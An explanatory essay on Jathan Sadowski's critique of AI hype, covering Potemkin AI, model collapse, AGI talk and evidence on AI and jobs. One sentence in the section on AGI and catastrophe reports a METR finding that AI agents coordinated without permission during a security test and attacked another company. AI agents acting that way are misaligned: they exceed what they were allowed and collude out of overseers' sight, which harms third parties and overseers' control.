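# Jathan Sadowski's critique of generative AI hype and investment

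## Who Jathan Sadowski is and how he analyses technology

Jathan Sadowski is a scholar of technology and political economy at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia. He studies digital systems by asking who pays for them, who profits from them and whose work keeps them running. Since 2018 he has asked those questions about artificial intelligence, and more recently about generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content after training on large amounts of data. His main claim is that consumer demand for these products has never been large enough to justify the money invested in them. He argues that the push comes from companies and investors who hope AI will let them produce value without workers, and that inflated promises keep the investment going in the meantime.

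That claim rests on a general theory of how technology and capitalism are related, and is hard to judge without knowing the theory.

### Career and main statements

Sadowski was born on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi, went to high school in South Dakota and was the first in his family to go to college. He received his doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology from Arizona State University in 2016. He was writing for general readers well before that, and The New Inquiry's author page, *Jathan Sadowski*, lists a 2013 essay on Google Glass and a 2015 essay on resisting algorithms. He is now a senior lecturer in the Faculty of Information Technology at Monash University, where he also holds an Australian Research Council fellowship. Much of his academic research is about insurance, and his current project, which runs from January 2026 to the end of 2029, is about insurance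 and climate risk.

In his first book, *Too Smart* (2020), Sadowski argued that "smart" devices serve the pursuit of profit and power by extracting data from the people who use them. In the summer of 2020, he and the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. launched *This Machine Kills*, a weekly podcast on technology and political economy. His second book, *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), distils many of the ideas he developed on the podcast, according to Kevin Crane's identically titled 2025 review for the socialist website Counterfire.

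Leaving the podcast aside, his main public statements on AI and the politics of technology are these:

- August 2018: *Potemkin AI*, in the online magazine Real Life, on services sold as automated that depend on hidden human workers.
- August 2021: *I’m a Luddite. You should be one, too*, a defence of the machine breakers and a call for a modern version of their movement.
- January 2025: an essay for the news site Futurism, which opens, in the extract that beSpacific's *AI Is Like Tinkerbell* reproduces, by comparing the AI boom to a fairy who lives only while the audience claps.
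- 2025: *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, which describes AI as the latest attempt at a "perpetual value machine", his term for a machine that would yield endless surplus value without labour.
- February 2025: a long interview with Justin Hendrix, editor of the non-profit outlet Tech Policy Press, published as *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*.
- June 2025: a comment in *Nature* arguing that research on computer vision hides its part in creating surveillance technology.
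- November 2025: an appearance at a Columbia University conference, *New Luddism*, on resistance to technology at work.

The argument changed little over those seven years. In 2018 Sadowski was already writing that investors look to AI to eliminate labour costs, and that promises attract investment, which pays for more promises, "until the bubble bursts". He was therefore sceptical before scepticism became fashionable. But he also formed his view before the systems he now applies it to had been built, which is a reason to check it against them carefully.

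### The mechanic and the Luddite

Sadowski wants his readers to ask the questions of both figures in the book's title. A mechanic asks how a machine works, what it actually does and how someone could repair or rebuild it. A Luddite asks why its owners built it, whose purposes it serves and whether it should exist. Sadowski told Hendrix that many books on technology, including his own *Too Smart*, present conclusions, such as that bias is bad or that technology causes inequality. He thinks such work is important, but he wanted this book to teach a way of reaching those conclusions.

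Sadowski's model of the mechanic comes from his upbringing. His father was a shipyard electrician, his stepfather was a carpenter and mason, and he persuaded a science teacher to teach him welding in the lunch hour. This gave him "mechanical curiosity", a habit of opening things up to see what is inside. He doesn't think everyone should learn to code, but he objects to companies using law and software locks to stop people from opening up the things they own. His example is the tractor maker John Deere. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for competition and consumer protection, had just sued the company over farmers' right to repair their equipment. In his essay on Potemkin AI, he takes the same approach to software, looking for the people who do the work behind services advertised as clever programs.

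The word "Luddite" is now mostly an insult. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, usually at night, between 1811 and 1816. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, a probably legendary apprentice said to have smashed two knitting frames in a rage. In his 2021 essay, Sadowski disputes three common beliefs about the Luddites.

The Luddites chose which machines to smash. A single factory might hold machines belonging to several owners, and the Luddites would destroy only those of owners who paid badly, ignored safety or sped up the work. They were skilled workers who knew the technology from using it every day, and they did not object to invention as such. Sadowski relies here on the historian Adrian Randall, who points out that one of their targets, the gig mill, had been in use for more than a century. The power loom, too, was decades old. The Luddites revolted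 because factory owners had begun to use such machines to displace workers and weaken their position. The owners won. Parliament made frame breaking a hanging offence, and the army hunted the Luddites down.

Sadowski draws a test from this history. It involves finding out how a machine works and then what it does to people's livelihoods and communities. If the machine causes irreparable harm, and nobody could feasibly modify it to stop the harm, it doesn't deserve to exist. A machine that someone could fix or put under better control would pass, so fewer machines would fail than the word "Luddite" suggests. Sadowski also says that technology should be under democratic control and is worthwhile only insofar as it benefits society. But the test is incomplete because he gives no rule for weighing a benefit to one group against a harm to another, which is most of the difficulty with a technology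 as general as AI.

### Capital, surplus value and rent

The theory behind the Luddite's questions is Karl Marx's, and three of its terms come up constantly in what Sadowski writes about AI.

Capital, in Marx's sense, is wealth that its owner uses to gain more wealth. A loom in a museum would become capital if an owner hired weavers to run it for profit. Sadowski also uses the word, as Marxists commonly do, for owners and investors, for example when he says that workers "get in capital's way".

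Surplus value is the value workers produce beyond what they are paid, which in Marx's theory is the source of profit. If a weaver's work adds £10 of value to yarn in a day and the wage is £6, the other £4 is surplus value, and it goes to the owner. To increase it, the owner can pay less, lengthen the day or speed up the work. The Luddites singled out owners for practices including low pay and speed-ups, so on Sadowski's reading they understood the theory decades before Marx wrote it down.

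Rent is income from controlling access to something others need, rather than from producing something. Sadowski thinks much of what looks like innovation in Silicon Valley is rent. According to MC Forelle (2026), in *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, his chapter on landlords argues that technology companies profit mainly by capturing value that others create, through subscriptions, onerous terms of service and products turned into services. Sadowski disagrees with writers on the left, such as the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who call this a new feudalism, because landlords have always been part of capitalism. Crane explains that calling them feudal makes room for the libertarian idea that a real capitalism exists somewhere and is dynamic and good.

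Sadowski similarly calls data a form of capital, though others usually call it a resource, like oil. He argues that companies collect data to have more of it, and keep collecting it even when they admit they have no current or planned use for it.

Sadowski's most general claim is that technology and capitalism cannot be separated. They "have fused together into a dual system: technological capitalism", he writes on the second page of *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (quoted in Enej Zorman's 2025 review for the Slovenian journal *Teorija in praksa*). This happens partly through funding. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, decide which technologies get built, and they favour those that can grow fast and pay off quickly. Sadowski thinks that people in the industry eventually can't imagine technology developing in any other way, a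 condition he calls "innovation realism".

He contrasts this view with that of Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is probably the best-known critique of the data industry. In an interview, he tells Hendrix that Zuboff thinks capitalism corrupted the technology companies, a one-sentence summary she might not accept. Sadowski argues that there was nothing to corrupt, because these companies are "the apex capitalists" and behave as capitalists have for 300 years. The disagreement affects which remedies might work. If good companies went wrong, regulation might fix them, but Sadowski thinks the problem is who owns the technology and what they want it for.

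This is in some tension with his own history of the Luddites. If the gig mill did no great harm for a hundred years and then became intolerable when factory owners redeployed it, the machine could be distinguished from its use. Sadowski's position is easier to defend as a claim about the companies that now build digital systems than about machines in general, and he sometimes puts it that way himself. He wrote in *Potemkin AI* that the problem isn't necessarily AI itself but the hype and the goals that drive its development, and he named a colleague whose AI research he considered useful.

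### What he recommends

When Hendrix asked when the public might start smashing data centres, Sadowski mentioned a crowd that had wrecked and burned a driverless Waymo car in the San Francisco Bay Area, and called the act cathartic. But he does not tell people to destroy machines. He said the problems are now society-wide and need political solutions.

One of his proposals is that employees decline to use AI tools their boss introduces, such as Microsoft's Copilot, on the grounds that the tools make the work worse, cost more and bring no return on the investment. He argues that companies sell AI by talking as though its future had already arrived, so that people will adapt to it before it works as promised. When he gave the interview in January 2025, he thought workplace norms were still forming and refusal could still affect them. Once a tool becomes standard practice, he said, it is hard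 to resist whether or not it is any better.

Arguing from the employer's return on investment is a little odd for a Marxist, and the tactic works only where the facts support it. If a tool saves money and does the job well, the business case favours adopting it. The worker then has to fall back on the Luddite's question of whose purposes the tool serves, which is unlikely to persuade a manager.

His other proposal is enforcement. He praises Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, for making companies that had obtained data illegally delete both the data and the algorithms built from it. Sadowski calls this a Luddite action because the state examined a technology, found that its makers had wronged people in building it, and had it destroyed. This is a stronger remedy than a fine, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business. But its use depends on who runs the agency,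 and the administration that appointed Khan left office the day after Sadowski spoke. His 2021 essay goes further, calling for antitrust action to break up the largest technology companies and for public institutions to manage data as a collective good.

### How reviewers received the book

Most of the published reviews are favourable, and most come from people who already share the book's politics or at least its suspicion of the industry. Counterfire and Red Pepper, which both reviewed it, are socialist outlets, and the Left Book Club has issued its own edition. Samuel DiBella reviewed it for the LSE Review of Books, and the publisher, University of California Press, quotes his praise for how it packs a decade of research into "clear, if academic, prose". Aisha Kadiri (2025) reviewed it for the journal *Surveillance & Society*. These reviews are little evidence of whether an economist or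 an AI engineer would find the book convincing. Sadowski does not appear to have published a reply to any of his reviewers.

The sharpest complaint from the left is about what to do next. In *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, a review for Red Pepper, Paula Lacey (2025) admires the chapters on labour and landlords but notes that the two title figures disappear until the conclusion, which makes only "vague allusions to 'smashing'". Lacey doubts that a politics of individual refusal could have enough force. Sadowski's interview is more concrete than the book Lacey describes, but an employee turning down Copilot is also a highly individual form of refusal. Crane noticed the open ending too, but was more forgiving and attributed it to Sadowski's distrust of anyone selling a utopia.

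Academic reviewers raise different problems. Zorman finds that the book sometimes lacks depth, and notes that Sadowski admits this, given how much ground he covers. Forelle calls it an excellent resource but objects that Sadowski writes in broad generalisations and rarely looks at how technologies work out in particular places. Forelle also says he uses too little feminist and decolonial research, and keeps closely to Marxist theory without considering its weaknesses.

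Forelle doesn't say which weaknesses. The one that matters most for AI is probably the premise that only human labour creates new value. Crane gives the Marxist argument that capital is accumulated surplus labour, so making labour worthless would make capital worthless too. Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject this and count machines as productive in their own right. If they are right, a fully automated firm could in principle make a profit, and Sadowski's case that investors are chasing an impossibility loses its theoretical support. Much of what he says doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value, including his claims that owners buy machines to cut their wage bills and that software companies collect rent.

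## His claim that AI's abilities are inflated, and how it has held up

Sadowski's argument that companies exaggerate what AI can do doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value, and it has changed with the technology. In 2018 he argued that people were secretly doing the machines' work, and in 2023 that AI would degrade by training on its own output. By 2025 he was criticizing the industry's talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for or feared AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

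### Potemkin AI

"Potemkin AI" is a name for services that are presented as automated but secretly run on human work. It refers to the Russian minister who supposedly built fake villages to impress Catherine the Great. Sadowski's essay in Real Life opens with two older tricks. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770, had a chess master inside the cabinet. Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck of the 1730s seemed to digest its food, but Vaucanson had loaded the droppings beforehand.

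People often call AI a black box, meaning they can see its inputs and outputs but nothing in between. Sadowski thinks the makers of Potemkin AI go further by giving a false account of what is inside. Kempelen, for example, opened his cabinet before every exhibition and let the audience inspect the gears.

Sadowski argues that AI's abilities are inflated for profit and power. Investors will pay more for software than for an office full of clerks, and the clerks can do the work until the software is ready. His example of power is Chinese police surveillance. The New York Times had reported that teams of people were still sorting photos by hand in systems the police hoped AI would one day run. Anyone who believes that a tireless machine is watching will behave accordingly, so the police benefit even if the machine doesn't exist.

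One of his main examples, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, fits the definition badly. It is an online marketplace where employers post small tasks, such as tagging pictures, for a median wage that one study put at around $2 an hour. Sadowski concedes that Amazon is open about using people. He objects that the interface lets employers command workers as though they were software. That may be a good complaint, but it is about how the platform treats workers, and Amazon isn't deceiving its customers. He later took the term into academic work with the chapter "Planetary Potemkin AI", in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital Work in the Planetary Market* (2022), a collection on the worldwide trade in online labour.

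AI services can rely on human labour in different ways. If people secretly run the whole service, the customer is paying for software that doesn't exist, and the term "Potemkin AI" fits exactly. Other services use software for routine cases and a person for hard ones, as when a remote operator helps a driverless car that has got stuck. Whether that is Potemkin AI depends on how often the person steps in and what the seller has told the customer. With a language model that people only helped to train, workers label examples and rate answers, often for very low pay, but they don't write the model's replies to users. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* similarly distinguishes between workers who pretend to be AI systems and the exploitation of vulnerable communities for data work.

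In November 2025 Sadowski pointed to a new example, an "AI notetaker" that was really a person. The description fits Fireflies, a company that transcribes business meetings. Its co-founder Sam Udotong had just described its early days on LinkedIn. Wilkins, in *Founder Admits His “AI Transcription” Startup Was Just Him Joining People’s Meetings*, quotes Udotong as writing that in 2017 the company charged $100 a month for an AI that was "really just two guys". One of the founders would dial in to a customer's meeting as "Fred", take notes in silence and send them ten minutes later. They did this for more than 100 meetings. When readers objected, Udotong said that early enterprise customers had known there was a "human in the loop". His own post seems to contradict this, since it says the founders told customers an AI would join the meeting.

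If the post is accurate, Fireflies was Potemkin AI in 2017. But the founders have since automated the note-taking, and automatic transcription is now an ordinary product. The example shows that two founders misled their customers eight years before Sadowski cited it, but it provides very little evidence about what AI could do by then. It also illustrates a possibility he allowed for in 2018, that hidden workers may be doing the work only until software can.

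Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail site with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, faces US fraud charges. Prosecutors allege that he told investors the app needed no human help outside certain "edge cases", when its real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand (U.S. Department of Justice, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate, told staff that the figures were a trade secret, and raised more than $40 million. He pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

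The findings against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, are firmer. Presto told investors that its product eliminated human order taking. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that the first version of Presto's own system turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered every order. A later version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a worker about 70% of the time. Presto had advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. One executive objected internally that "AI is doing NONE of the work", although the software did transcribe the speech. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

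Presto's figures were deceptive, but it could have sold the same product honestly with the same workers. For most services, asking what share of the work people do, and whether the seller has disclosed it, is more useful than asking whether the service is "really" AI.

It is unclear how common such deception is. The prosecutors in the Nate case treat it as a crime that harms an otherwise legitimate industry by diverting money from honest start-ups. Sadowski wrote that it is not limited to a few bad actors, but he offers a list of cases, which isn't enough to show who is right.

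In his 2018 essay, Sadowski also claimed that even dull clickwork was still too advanced for machines. This is no longer true. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that the chatbot classified texts more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers, at a small fraction of the cost. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on the same platform to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model to do it. The experiment was small, but it showed the reverse of Kempelen's trick, with a machine doing work that the customer had paid a person to do.

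### Habsburg AI and model collapse

A lab that bought those summaries as samples of human writing would have trained its next model partly on the output of an earlier one. Sadowski had already coined a term for the possible result, "Habsburg AI", on his podcast. He announced it in a tweet of February 2023, which Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* (2026) quotes. A system trained too heavily on the output of other generative AIs, he wrote, "becomes an inbred mutant, likely with exaggerated, grotesque features". The Spanish Habsburgs married their cousins and nieces for generations, which gave them a distinctive jaw and led to many infant deaths, and the line died out in 1700. The writer Ed Zitron, not Sadowski, described Habsburg AI as something ever more generic and empty.

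Researchers call the measured effect model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy when developers repeatedly train models on generated data. To see how it can happen, someone could fit a bell curve to 100 measurements, draw 100 new numbers from that curve, fit a new curve to only the new numbers, and repeat. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, measures spread around the sample's own average, which is always a little closer to the sample than the true centre is. The fitted variance, the standard measure of spread, is therefore 1% too small on average in each round. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. The centre also shifts at random, because each curve inherits the chance errors of the one before and the real measurements are no longer used to correct them.

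Something similar can happen to a language model. If a rare fact never appears in one model's output, the next model can't learn it from that output.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature. They further trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Around the same time, researchers at Rice and Stanford universities found that image generators trained on generated pictures became more generic and accumulated visual flaws, which is closer to the grotesque features Sadowski had imagined. He deserves some credit for tweeting his prediction before any of these results.

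In August 2024 he told the news agency AFP, in a report that NDTV carried, that the term "has aged very well". In the same interview he was more careful about the remedy, calling it an open question "how much synthetic data is too much". Synthetic data is training material that AI has generated.

Whether models collapse depends more on what happens to the real data than on how much generated data there is. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models got steadily worse when generated data replaced the old data at each round, but did not collapse when it was added to the old data. This held for language models, image models and models of molecules. In a simplified mathematical case, they also proved that when data is added this way, the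 error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

The bell curve behaves the same way. If each round adds its 100 new numbers to the earlier ones and refits the curve to all of them, the expected shrinkage gets smaller each time, because the new numbers make up a smaller share of the total. The total expected shrinkage is less than 2%, even after infinitely many rounds.

This is much closer to what developers do. Anton Lozhkov, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, told AFP that training on repeated rounds of synthetic data "is simply not done in reality", and that his company sometimes discards as much as 90% of the data it collects. Older human writing remains on the web as machine-written text is added, and a lab that saved a copy in 2020 still has it.

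Leading labs have since come to rely on synthetic data deliberately. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that, in developing its R1 model, it had the model attempt large numbers of reasoning problems, kept the correct solutions, and trained on about 600,000 of them. In July 2025 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, reported that rewording good source texts for its Kimi K2 model worked better than repeating them. Anthropic wrote in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*, that its Claude models use the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. In each case a correct answer, a human source text or a written standard guides the result, an outside influence that the analogy with Habsburg inbreeding leaves out.

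So the prediction has failed for the leading models, which improved greatly during the years when they should have been decaying. A milder version may still be true. A checker can reject a wrong proof, but no comparable test exists for stale prose, so a model's style could become less varied even as its scores rise. Anyone who trains a model indiscriminately on web data also still runs the risk that Shumailov and colleagues measured.

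### AGI and catastrophe as sales talk

Sadowski's remarks on AGI are mostly ridicule. In the interview with Hendrix, he said the industry had gone straight from promoting cryptocurrency and NFTs, and from the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, to announcing that it was building "the techno cyber God of artificial general intelligence". People who had just stopped taking these companies seriously heard them talk about world domination. He considers such talk part of what sociologists call the business of expectations, which means selling a future as though it had already arrived.

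Sadowski's argument is a plausible account of why executives talk this way, since a company that needs enormous sums has every reason to say that something enormous is coming. That motive is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. To conclude that "AGI is hype", he needs evidence about what AI can do. In the interview he mostly offers the industry's bad record, which is a fair reason for suspicion but concerns different products.

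Neither that interview nor the Potemkin essay discusses warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. His general theory suggests that he would see such warnings as promotion too, since they imply that AI is very powerful, but this is an inference. Others make the point openly. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a review of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, lists "hysteria about the existential threat" of AGI alongside hype about generative AI. The book argues that presenting existing dangers as AI dangers makes the technology look all-powerful and helps companies that want less scrutiny.

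Safety researchers reply that such warnings predate the companies selling chatbots. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published one in 1960. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio has given similar warnings while working at a university. In August 2026, a report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave these concerns some support. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* found that OpenAI agents had coordinated without permission during a security test and attacked another company.

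This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are advertising. It doesn't show that the warnings are correct, since disinterested people can also be wrong. Some executives who issue warnings also stand to gain from rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Testing the systems is the way to settle these questions.

### What current models can do

METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025, two months after Sadowski spoke to Hendrix, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every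 3.6 months.

A 27-hour task takes most of a working week. No hidden staff could be producing these results, and no reasonable reading of them fits the idea that AI merely simulates ability. But succeeding half the time would be poor for an employee, and the tasks AI can complete reliably are shorter. The tasks tested also have answers that someone can check, which is true of only some of the work people do.

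In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. The models preferred their own output to better work by people. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, models also fall short of professionals most of the time.

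I would not average these findings into a verdict that the truth lies in the middle.

Epoch AI's results are direct evidence that anyone who says AI can already do most intellectual work as well as people is exaggerating. But people who said in early 2025 that AI would soon handle long and difficult software jobs were right. Sadowski told Hendrix that companies were trying to gain time for AI to work "in anything approximating the way people claim". They got enough time to develop AI that works that way for programming.

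The claim that AI's abilities are inflated is strongest for systems that these tests don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor liken using "AI" for many different technologies to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. They are most critical of predictive AI, which organisations use to guess who will commit a crime, cheat on benefits or do well in a job. They found remarkably little published evidence that it works. In his 2018 essay, Sadowski worried about secret software in criminal sentencing, which is a form of predictive AI. A language model's success at programming isn't evidence that such software can predict what a defendant will do.

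## Replacing workers: the hope he describes and what has happened to jobs

Language models' progress at programming also bears on Sadowski's claim that investors are paying for AI in the hope of doing without employees. He calls what they hope to get the "perpetual value machine", a name that recalls the perpetual motion machine, a physically impossible device that would run forever without fuel.

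### The perpetual value machine

The argument has five steps:

1. Profit comes from surplus value, which only workers produce.
2. Those workers also want wages and time off, and they complain when a boss works them 16 hours a day.
3. Owners therefore look for a machine that would yield surplus value without workers.
4. AI is the latest attempt, and the hope that it will succeed explains much of the investment and the hype.
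5. The attempt cannot succeed.

Sadowski told Hendrix that the search was "quixotic", but he didn't explain why it has to fail. Crane finds two reasons in the book. The practical one is that even the most advanced models need some human input to be reliable, so they remain tools. The other is Marx's theory that capital is only accumulated surplus labour. According to Forelle, the chapter on labour also says that owners rush largely untested systems into use partly to keep themselves at the top.

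An example shows why Marx's theory leads to the last step. Suppose ten identical firms make the same product. Each week, the workers at each firm add 100 in value to the materials and receive 60 in wages, which leaves the owner 40. One firm then buys a machine that does all its workers' jobs and costs 20 a week to run and replace. The other nine firms still set the market price, so the automated firm still takes in 100 above the cost of its materials, and its profit doubles from 40 to 80.

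Then the other nine copy it. In Marx's theory, a machine adds only its own cost to the value of what it makes, so the product is now worth 20 more than its materials, which only covers the machine. If only this industry had automated, its owners could still share in the surplus value produced by workers elsewhere, because investors move their money towards higher profits. If every industry automates, no workers are producing surplus value, so the owners have together removed the source of their profits, even though each acted sensibly.

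Most economists, who count machines as productive too, would agree that competition eliminates the first firm's extra profit. But they would expect the price to stay high enough to give owners an ordinary return on the machine, since otherwise nobody would buy one. A firm that kept the machine to itself could keep charging more than that, and Sadowski would call the extra income rent.

Singling out labour is also open to objection. *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, discusses the point that human and non-human work jointly cause any output. An economist who measured costs in something other than labour time could "equally talk of surplus oil value, surplus corn value, or surplus energy value". For instance, if an economy grows more corn than it uses up, an accountant could attribute the whole surplus to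 corn.

Marxists reply that machines transfer value without creating it. *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Cosmonaut, 2021) uses the example of a restaurant oven. If the oven costs 10,000 and lasts for 10,000 meals, it adds 1 to the value of each. This is a reasonable way to spread the oven's cost, but it doesn't show that the oven can't contribute more than it cost. The reply depends on the assumption that labour is the only source of new value, which is the point in dispute.

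AI makes it harder to defend the claim that only human labor creates value. If software did everything a paid clerk does, Marxists would need some reason other than the work itself to say that only the clerk creates value. They could answer that value is a relation between people, and that a clerk, unlike software, sells time for a wage and can refuse to. That answer is coherent, but it turns the claim into one about what "value" means, which no longer clearly predicts that an automated company would lose money.

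Owners would hope to replace workers with AI whether or not Marx was right, since they would want to buy for 20 what used to cost 60. But the claim that they cannot succeed depends on the labour theory of value. Without that theory, the question is how much of people's work AI can do, which has to be settled by evidence.

One version of the worry about every firm automating doesn't rely on Marx. Third Bit's *When the Algorithm Comes for You* points out that a firm keeps all the wages it saves but suffers only part of the loss when the people it dismissed stop spending. If twenty firms share a market equally and one dismisses workers who had spent their whole 60 in wages there, that firm saves 60 and loses 3 in sales, while its rivals lose the other 57. Every firm therefore has a reason to automate, even if all of them end up with fewer customers. This shows how owners could collectively harm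 themselves, but not that profit would vanish, because owners and governments buy things too.

### Whether AI is replacing workers

AI may be affecting jobs in three ways that people often confuse. It may do the work of people who then lose their jobs. Employers may use it to make their remaining staff work faster or under closer control. Companies may also cut staff to free up money for AI, whether or not it can do those people's work.

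The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI could replace some paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. In the original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

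This is a very large rise in thirteen months, and it weakens the practical reason to think AI must remain a tool. But the index measures projects, not jobs. It doesn't show whether any client stopped hiring people, or what it would cost to find and redo the 59% of projects that fell short. It also leaves out physical work and most of what employees do with colleagues and customers.

Employers increasingly blame AI for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160% more than a year earlier, when AI's share was about 5%. Yet total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).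 A drop in government job cuts accounted for more than half of that decline.

These figures are weak evidence of replacement. The number of cuts blamed on AI rose more than sixteenfold between October and November, to 20,992, and AI's abilities did not change that much in a month. A few large announcements are a more likely cause of the increase. The cuts are also only planned, and some plans are long-term. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

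Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI-washing". In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer thinks that many and perhaps most of these announcements are AI-washing, often by companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute who shares much of Sadowski's scepticism, gives no count. Asking which tasks the software has taken over is one way to check. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers' plans to name the work that AI changes.

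Payroll records are better evidence because they show who has a job. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) covers 72 industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that were already operating before ChatGPT had a net loss of jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. The quarterly pace was no faster than between 2019 and 2022, and new workplaces added more jobs than the older ones lost. Payroll did not fall overall, and it did not fall more in the industries most exposed to AI. Computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to language models, is a possible exception because its payroll has declined from a peak in late 2022.

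This doesn't rule out an effect. According to the study, industry payrolls would look the same at this stage whether AI was spreading slowly or having no effect. The data also end in the first quarter of 2026, well before Fable 5.2 came out. More recent figures still show no sign of mass unemployment. The US rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

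If AI is starting to replace people, the effect should appear first among beginners in occupations exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews the research and finds it mixed. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by a relative 16% after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that companies adopting AI came to employ fewer junior staff relative to senior staff, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than because more left. But Chandar compared more and less exposed occupations in a US government survey and found no systematic difference.

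Slower hiring is the most plausible sign so far that AI is replacing workers, but it could be missed in a count of layoffs because employers rarely announce the people they didn't hire.

If a company replaces workers with AI without losing output, its productivity, or output per worker, must rise. Around 80% of some 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia told Yotzov and colleagues (2026) that AI had made no measurable difference to their employment or productivity over three years. Scherer cites a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% less productive, though they believed it had made them more productive by about the same amount. That result is a reason not to rely on workers' own impressions, but the study tested tools that are now more than a year old. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claims that AI coding tools have raised output per engineer by 30% since early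 2025. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a survey of all kinds of firms could easily miss a gain confined to programming.

On this evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of some young workers but has not yet reduced overall employment. Owners do not have the machine Sadowski says they want. He would expect this result, but it would also be likely early in the spread of a technology that works.

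### Faster and more closely controlled work

An owner can profit from AI without replacing anyone. If managers use it to speed up work and the workers in the earlier example add 120 a week for the same 60 in wages, the surplus rises from 40 to 60.

In March 2026, Sadowski and his co-host discussed two studies of workloads in an episode of This Machine Kills called "Efficiently Drowning in Work". One of the studies was presented in the Harvard Business Review as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. According to the episode's description, the podcast's view was "validated yet again" by detailed evidence that AI makes work more intense and adds to it.

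Such findings fit Sadowski's theory well, since speed-ups were among the Luddites' complaints. They fit less well with his advice to refuse Microsoft's Copilot because it brings no return on investment. If the tool gets more work out of each employee, the employer is presumably getting something for its money, unless the extra work is correcting the software's mistakes. Scherer thinks this is common and that low-quality AI output frequently slows people down. A heavier workload alone doesn't show which is happening, so studies of work intensity need to measure output as well.

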